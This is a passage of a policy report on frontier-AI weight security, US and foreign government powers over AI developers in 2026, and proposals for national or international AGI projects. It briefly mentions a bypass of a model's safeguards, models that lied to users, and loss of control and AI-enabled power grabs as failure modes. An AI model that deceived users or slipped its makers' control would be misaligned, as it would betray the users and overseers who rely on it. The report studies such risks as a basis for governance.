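| Authorization for federal use | None, as no agency will use the model yet | Nothing | Nobody |
| Industry certification | Registration and an outside audit, if the company is a member | Whatever the members have agreed | Nobody |
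| Voluntary collaboration | None | The company may ask for more help | Nobody |
| Belfield's later stages | Risk assessment and approval before training | Regulators may require more safeguards; intelligence agencies help with security | The regulator |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yearly audit and protection of the weights | The company shares measurements with CAISI; assessors review internal use | Nobody |
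| Frontier Act | Yearly audit and a licensed verifier | The company must report any catastrophic risk, even from internal use | The commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent |

Several schemes would do little to detect the most important event in this scenario. RAND's government-enforced standards would cover the company early, but only because of its computing power. A rival that reached the same ability with 8 × 10^25 operations would face only basic requirements and a yearly audit. OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI test just before the public release, six months too late, though the periodic assessments might catch the model sooner.

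Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. It would apply only to systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so it would not cover this model during its six months of internal use.

Suppose the regulator decides that the model needs SL5. Under RAND's design, the company might have 30 days to correct a critical failure, but constructing shielded buildings and vetting staff takes years. The regulator could stop the work, accept weaker protection, or, if the government had already built a secure site, have the company move the weights there.

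## What powers over AI developers do governments already use?

The US government has already used existing law to force frontier models offline. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export rules, and the company's two most capable models were unavailable for nearly three weeks. Congress has passed no general law on frontier developers, so officials have relied on voluntary agreements, purchasing decisions and statutes written for other purposes. These tools give officials a good deal of influence over who uses a finished model, but much less over how well a company guards it.

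### Testing by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the office now called CAISI test their models. CAISI has since renegotiated the terms to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who got around them.

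No statute requires a company to sign a testing agreement, and CAISI cannot delay a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put models on the US government's classified networks, and it held a Pentagon contract worth $200 million. It refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use", and Anthropic would not agree.

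In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two measures. One was to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers'. The other was to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would push it out of military work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that Anthropic was a danger to it.

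The Pentagon chose the second measure, so no court has decided whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to supply a version of its model that it does not sell. Officials routinely use the act to have their orders for existing products filled first. Making engineers retrain a model would be a much broader use of the act.

President Biden had used the act more gently on AI developers. In October 2023, he used its information-gathering powers to order companies to report large training runs and the physical and digital measures protecting their model weights. This is probably the closest a federal rule in force has come to regulating weight security, but it only required companies to describe their protections. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

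Trump and Hegseth announced on February 27 that the government would drop Anthropic. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged one designation in a California court and the other in Washington, and got opposite results (Anthropic, 2026).

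The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert military systems. Judge Rita Lin suspended the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under this law in March and struck it down on August 27, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

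The law in the Washington case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined in April to suspend this designation while it considered the case, although it thought Anthropic would likely suffer some irreparable harm. On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but decided that motives don't matter under this law.

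Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, under the majority's reading, the government could label an ordinary software supplier a risk for being able to push out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials from both parties' administrations have backed Anthropic, noting that Hegseth signed the formal determination four days after announcing the result. Morse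 (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

The designation deprives Anthropic of one large customer and that customer's contractors, but it cannot force the company to change a model. Other federal agencies may still buy Claude. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

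In June the White House made the government's position in this dispute general purchasing policy. The memorandum that offers willing companies help with security also requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without government approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. The same agency could therefore help protect a company's data center while using its contracts to loosen the company's restrictions.

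### Early access under the June order

Three days before that memorandum, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order on early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies running critical infrastructure, and help to choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days.

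All of this is formally voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorize a licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the review is too short or the criteria are too narrow. The criteria look narrow because they cover only hacking. A model that could automate AI research, the ability most often linked to SL5, would qualify only if it were also very good at hacking, which it probably would be.

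The order's security conditions cover how the government handles models that developers share with it. They don't require developers to protect their own weights. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could create a new target for attackers.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article from October, lists some of what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable and that the tests can stay secret. But De Mooy wants a public threshold for AI, equivalent to the key length in encryption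 export rules, which any company could look up. This seems right, since a developer can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know what triggers one.

### Nineteen days offline

Ten days after the order on voluntary access, the government imposed a mandatory requirement on Anthropic. Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, one of Anthropic's two newest models, and use it to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic considered the problem minor and said other companies' models shared it. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a license for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department uses such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment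 to particular parties in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Soon afterwards he withdrew the controls entirely, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US institutions.

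In return, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman). Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

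The legal basis for the letter is shaky. The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One comes from a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second has some basis in fact, because a foreign intelligence service would want a model that writes working attacks, but it doesn't explain a restriction on users in Canada.

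The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but the withdrawal may leave the court with nothing to decide.

Few officials had a say in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. The order never appeared in the Federal Register. At the G7 summit in June, French President Macron warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it, according to National Law Review's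 *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

The letter's clause on employees mattered most for AI development. US developers rely so heavily on foreign researchers that a license requirement for them could halt a company's research even if the government never ordered it to stop. The Commerce Department often attaches conditions to licenses, and it could in principle require better protection of model weights. Nothing public suggests that it did so in June, when the stated concern was what users could do with the model.

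### Has the government created a license?

OpenAI had planned a wide release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on June 26. According to Axios, the administration approved a wide release on July 8. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only" because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view in June.

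The GPT-5.6 release worked like a license, because OpenAI wanted to launch, the government asked it to wait, and it waited until officials approved. But the evidence comes mainly from two companies in one summer, and no developer has publicly tested what would happen if it refused. Conner may well be right about the pressure, though a real license would also give a company a written standard to meet and a decision it could challenge in court.

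That lack of rules worries people with very different politics. The James Madison Institute fears that an administration able to hold up a release could extract concessions, perhaps over what a model may say. Conner imagines one political party getting a new model before an election while the other has to wait. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and suggests that the order had more to do with the feud over military use than with the model. Conner accepts the power itself and wants Congress to let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with disclosure and court review.

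### The September accord

On September 29, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the process. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a shift from June's government review to self-policing.

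Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They are not legally binding, though the accord says it "may make sense" to put them into law later. A task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

Officials and the companies met on December 3 to set deadlines. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By January 31 it should have minimum internal standards and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House has announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

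The accord goes further than the June order in one respect, because its controls apply "during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could therefore look at a model that the company never releases. But the promises concern what the models can do and whether they break into other systems, and include nothing about protecting the model weights from theft.

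### State laws

The states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so the law covers some models before release.

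However, SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection for model weights. A company could publish a plan to keep its weights at SL2, follow it and meet this part of the law. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. Theft by a foreign intelligence service would probably injure nobody, at least at first. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion.

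New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and is broadly similar but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits may matter more than the fines, because they give an outsider a chance to notice when a company's security falls short of what it has published.

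These laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. OpenAI has proposed that Congress copy the three laws into federal law and then stop states from setting their own rules.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union imposes the clearest legal duty to secure model weights. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order it off the European market.

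The EU's voluntary code of practice makes "adequate" more specific. A developer that signs must define which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outside groups. These are roughly the attackers at OC3, so the code implies something like SL3, although a company may aim higher. The duty applies to models that a company places on the European market, so a developer that kept its strongest model for its own research in California might avoid it.

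Britain relies mostly on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, and its National Cyber Security Centre publishes voluntary guidance on securing AI. Its strongest legal power is the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which requires buyers of large stakes in many AI companies to notify the government and lets it block the deals or attach conditions. These measures give Britain little say over American models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense institute RUSI, argues that Washington's measures have moved the question of who may use frontier models out of open politics and into national security.

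China requires a type of approval that the United States says it doesn't want. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The rules focus on model outputs and exempt the development of AI that isn't offered to the public. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, so requiring them to protect those weights would be pointless.

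The Chinese state seems more concerned about know-how. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the travelers might reveal confidential information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list limits on researchers' travel among the strictest measures for protecting algorithmic insights. The Chinese government apparently needed only to advise against travel, while an American company would find such limits hard to impose.

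### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Legal basis | Trigger | Does it reach development? | Does it set a security level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Voluntary agreements | The developer's consent | Tests some unreleased models; cannot stop work | No |
| Defense Production Act (threatened) | 1950 statute | A presidential order | Possibly; no court has decided | No |
| Supply-chain designation | Two procurement statutes; one use upheld, one struck down | The defense secretary finds a risk | No; removes the company from Pentagon work | No |
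| June order on early access | Executive order; no statute requires companies to take part | A classified test of hacking ability | Before release only | No |
| Export-control letter | 2018 statute and export rules | Commerce finds a national security risk | Yes, through foreign employees | No, though a license could carry conditions |
| Security partnerships | Presidential memorandum | The company is willing | Yes, as help | No |
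| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Signing it | Yes, in training | No |
| State laws | State statutes | In California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Partly, including internal use | No; California requires a description of weight security |
| EU AI Act | EU regulation | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Yes, for models it sells in Europe | "Adequate"; about SL3 under the code |
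| British investment law | 2021 statute | Buying a large stake in an AI company | No, except through conditions on a deal | No |
| Chinese registration | 2023 regulation | Offering a service to the public | No | Not for weights |

No government has publicly required an AI company to meet SL4 or SL5. Europe comes closest to naming a level, but companies there do not have to plan for attacks by states. In the United States, officials have used their strongest powers on customers and users. The measures that apply while a model is being trained mostly depend on the company's consent or involve the company describing its own precautions.

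Security requirements and help with security also come from different governments. Europe requires companies to protect their weights but has no program to vet their staff or warn them about particular spies. The US government offers both kinds of help but doesn't require companies to meet any security level. Neither approach is enough for SL5, where companies seem to need the state's help and may not pay for the rest on their own.

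### Control without a takeover

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), the research group Convergence Analysis predicted that the US government would gain control of AI companies while leaving them in private ownership, using one policy tool after another as national security concerns grew. The alternative then under discussion was a sudden government project like the one that built the atomic bomb.

The events of 2026 support much of this. Within eight months the government used procurement law, export law, an executive order and a signed accord to influence the same few companies, without buying any of them. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The powers also reinforced each other. After the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models with a letter, a polite request to OpenAI carried far more weight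 than it would have in May.

The thesis is less accurate as a prediction of steady growth. The Commerce Department withdrew its letter within three weeks, a judge struck down one of the two designations, and the administration followed its secret review with an accord that relies on self-policing. The administration had also dropped Biden's reporting rule, which gave officials more information about weight security than anything that replaced it.

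The Pentagon's campaign also fits the thesis badly because it drove Anthropic, a leading developer, out of military work, though officials remained interested in its Mythos model. A government set on gaining control would presumably want to work more closely with the company. Retaliation explains the episode at least as well. Judge Lin found good evidence of it, but the D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements.

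Still, the government's potential control over AI developers has grown even where its actual control has not, because it can withdraw an order without giving up the power it claimed in issuing it. The Commerce Department has said it may restore the license requirement, and later defense secretaries will be able to rely on the broad reading of "manipulate" unless the full D.C. Circuit intervenes. A future administration could use both against a company the government has no dispute with today.

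So far, government control mainly covers the release and use of AI models. A fuller soft nationalization would let officials decide who works on a model, when training begins or what research a company may pursue. The closest example is the NSA's request that companies pause their cryptography research, and no one has reported a legal order behind it.

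## What would a state-led AI project involve?

In a state-led AI project, officials decide whether and when to train a model, and the state receives the finished model to use as it likes. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report on a forecasting workshop, defines such a project by these two conditions. A company may still do all the work and keep a copy. A law that only lets the president halt a company's training run does not create a state-led project, and neither does a law that only makes the company hand over a copy afterwards. Both laws together might, so a government could end up leading AI development without ever announcing a project.

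None of the US government's 2026 measures meets both conditions. The proposals that would meet both are mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work people can. Many of the people who wrote them think AGI could soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at all mental work.

### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version of the idea in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner called it "the Project" and predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. This AGI could do ten years of research on AI methods in less than one, so a country that got it slightly earlier might soon be far ahead. Aschenbrenner also discussed a trillion-dollar computing cluster that would use a fifth of US electricity. Belfield thinks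 a state would probably have to pay for it.

Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, similarly recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) found earlier accounts vague and developed a more detailed scenario, the "US National Project". They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if it is built soon. In their scenario, the US government merges the country's frontier AI developers or backs one of them. It keeps chips and secrets from other countries and races to build AI far smarter than human experts. One possible goal is a military advantage large enough for the United States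 to stop everyone else's dangerous AI projects. Barnett and Scher argue against this plan and list seven ways it could fail.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Too small a lead | China overtakes the United States |
| Spread of dangerous abilities | Terrorists use advanced AI to make biological weapons |
| War | Russia threatens a nuclear attack to stop the project |
| Technical limits | Progress needs more computing power than the country has |
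| Misalignment | The AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and people lose control of it |
| No decisive advantage | Even superintelligence cannot overcome another country's nuclear deterrent |
| Bad governance | Someone uses the AI to seize power |

The project has to avoid all seven risks to succeed. If it had, for example, an independent 80% chance of avoiding each one, it would succeed about 21% of the time (0.8^7). Nobody knows the true figures. The risks are also linked, since a larger lead would leave more time for safety work.

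Several of these failures also threaten private development. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both a national project and today's light regulation. They think a national project would better keep AI from terrorists but would carry more risk of war and lasting dictatorship. They favor an international halt to frontier development over either approach, and concede that one project would be easier to halt than several.

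Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should start such a project and asks how to make one safer. The answer, based partly on interviews with experts, has seven parts:

1. Technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. Urgent warnings go through a channel like CRITIC, which carries critical intelligence to the president. In its first year CRITIC cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.
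2. Leaders and technical staff can both trigger an emergency pause, and each new stage needs a written case that it is safe.
3. A board of technical experts can refuse to let the project train a new model.
4. Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
5. A geopolitics division tracks foreign projects and plans for crises such as stolen weights or an attempted power grab.
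6. Another group develops ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI, such as controls built into chips.
7. The board limits how much authority the project gives to AI systems that do research, with closer oversight as they speed the work up.

The board matters most, because reports and audits only inform leaders who may want to continue anyway. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its powers by law, which would make the board harder for a president to overrule. Congress would also have to follow the project closely, which it barely did during the original Manhattan Project.

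Companies outside the project might have to stop frontier training even without a formal ban. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to direct scarce computing resources to the project, though lawyers dispute whether the act allows this without the involvement of Congress or the courts.

### Owning the companies

A state can own part of an AI company without leading its work. On June 5, 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI would donate shares to a proposed "Public Wealth Fund". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic did not take part.

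By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI has since sought, that stake would be worth $70 billion. When TIME later asked Trump about such stakes, he replied, "I might." The model for them is a 2025 deal in which the government paid the chipmaker Intel $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of its shares and got no board seat.

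A stake like that gives the government a share of the profits but no say over what the company trains. It could still affect regulation, because if officials suspended a model and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth, the government would lose $7 billion on its shares. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest.

Some critics object to any government stake. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for embracing state ownership after years of calling Democrats socialists. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major new technology prompts calls for central control on much the same grounds. That is a fair warning against panic, but it doesn't settle whether governments should control AI,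 since they did keep control of nuclear weapons.

Others want the state to take over completely. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not control. According to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in The Guardian in August that the United States should consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if investors decide that the companies can't make money. Models are expensive to train and go out of date within months, and Chinese developers give away competing models that are nearly as good. Schneier and Sanders think the laboratories would be valuable to the public even if the business failed.

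The biggest practical obstacle to nationalization is the price. Belfield considers nationalization very unlikely because the government would have to pay trillions of dollars or seize the companies and fight the owners in court. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at their recent valuations would cost more than $2.3 trillion, about 7% of annual US output. A failing company would be much cheaper, but the government would have to cover the running costs that made it fail.

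Some calls for nationalization are harder to interpret. In September, Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said that many of its clients would sue the AI companies "unless a process of nationalisation takes place". Mint's *Palantir’s Karp joins Altman, Amodei, Musk in calling for AI guardrails* presents Karp as favoring nationalization. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reads his remarks as accusing the companies of wanting the state to shield them from lawsuits. The quoted words fit either reading. Il Foglio also reports that Italy's Five Star Movement has called for "state-run" AI. It objects that the party confuses state ownership with national control of data, which private European companies could also provide.

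None of these arguments concerns theft, so they have little bearing on SL5.

### Sharing a project with other countries

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, modeled on the program that built the F-35 fighter. Allies would share the cost and contribute what the United States lacks, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. The US government would consult them but make the final decisions. Companies would profit, which should make them willing to take part. The partnership would begin with a pilot project and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. The F-35 program is an awkward model because it became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

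Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and resisting misuse. A national project comes first for security, and private companies come first for feasibility, since they already exist. These rankings are one author's judgments, and the allied project's last place on feasibility may outweigh its five first places.

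Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project that would give allies more power. Its model is Intelsat, an international body that built a satellite network and gave member countries votes in proportion to their investment. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Non-members that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access and some of the shares. Non-members that did not stop would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

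The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

Two technical measures would discourage the United States from taking over. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centers, half of which would be outside the United States. But spreading out the data centers conflicts with the draft SL5 standard, which makes it very hard to train one model across several sites. Forethought accepts that involving more countries could make secrets harder to keep.

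The most restrictive proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would make MAGIC the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would make cloud companies block any other training run above a set size. The paper suggests 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, so today the ban would reach far beyond the leading developers. MAGIC would first try to build provably safe systems as capable as existing ones, and would stop if it failed.

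Any country could join MAGIC and share the benefits, though security concerns might keep some members' scientists out of the most sensitive work. Hausenloy and colleagues do not try to show that countries would agree to the ban, and they admit that a single institution might find fewer good ideas than many competing groups.

### A company open to foreign investors

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes an alternative to a state-led project. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop them from training or selling a dangerous model, but it would promise not to nationalize them or impose punitive taxes. Bostrom thinks very fast progress might still require government officials inside the company.

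The idea is to give powerful people everywhere a reason to protect the company, and rival countries something to gain from its success. Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans owned equal parts of a national project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For worldwide share ownership, it is roughly 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

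That comparison covers wealth better than control. One version of the plan has several classes of shares, carrying between one and 1,000 votes per share. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes.

| Model | Owner | Who commands | Members | Companies outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project, as Barnett and Scher describe it | The US government or a favored company | The US government | US developers | Merged into the project or left behind |
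| Hastings-Woodhouse's safer version | The US government | Project leaders, with a board that can refuse training runs | The United States | Might lose access to computing power |
| Minority stake | Mostly private investors | The company | Any company that agrees | No change |
| Nationalization | The state | The state | The companies it takes over | Depends on the law |
| Belfield's partnership | Governments and companies | The US government, after consulting allies | The United States and its allies | Eventually join |
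| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | Countries and investors | The United States alone on ordinary decisions; a larger majority on major ones | Nine founders, then others | May win contracts; no frontier training of their own |
| MAGIC | Member countries | The consortium | Any country that accepts the ban | May not train above the threshold |
| Bostrom's open investment | Shareholders worldwide | The company, under the host government's rules | Anyone who can buy shares | Compete freely, or face a ban in the single-company version |

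### Does one project slow a race or start one?

Competition gives companies a reason to hurry and skimp on safety, and merging them would remove that reason. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) doubts that the gain would be large, because teams inside one project might still compete and governments can restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition also has some benefits, since rivals examine each other's systems and may publish safety research to look responsible.

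The article drew detailed objections on the online forum LessWrong, where it appeared as *Should there be just one western AGI project?*. One commenter compared each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. In the commenter's example, each draw has a 5% risk of catastrophe, so five projects together have a risk of 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

Forethought's side replied that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe, and that one careful company could find a method and share it. The objector doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors. The urn analogy also assumes that one bad system is enough to cause disaster, but well-behaved systems elsewhere might contain it. Later, after several companies had released models that lied to users, both sides became less confident that customers would punish unsafe companies. The defender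 of multiple projects still thought two were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

The larger disagreement is about China. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the US lead, which would leave more time to pause when the AI becomes dangerous. But China might pool its own resources in response, and an American president would find a pause harder to defend after an official promise to beat China. Barnett and Scher expect a national project to alarm other countries and possibly draw China into an arms race.

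A single project might also be slower. One LessWrong commenter blamed decades of disappointing progress in nuclear fusion on governments concentrating their money on a few big reactors. Another credited fusion's recent revival to better magnets and electronics. People who fear AI itself may welcome the delay, but bureaucracy would slow safety research too.

A lead would let a state-led project slow down only if the people in charge wanted to. CoinGape reports that in September 2026 Trump rejected calls from Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman for slower progress, saying "Whoever wins AI wins". A national project under this administration would therefore be more likely to speed up the race than to slow it. Another president might choose differently, so rules like Hastings-Woodhouse's would have to be in place before the project gained its lead.

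### Would one project be easier to secure?

A spy has more targets when three companies develop advanced AI than when a single national project does. In one LessWrong example, an attacker has a 50% chance of breaking into a single national project. With three separate projects, the attacker has to divide the effort and has a 33% chance against each, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.67^3, or about 70%. The example assumes that the three models are about equally worth stealing and that the attempts are independent.

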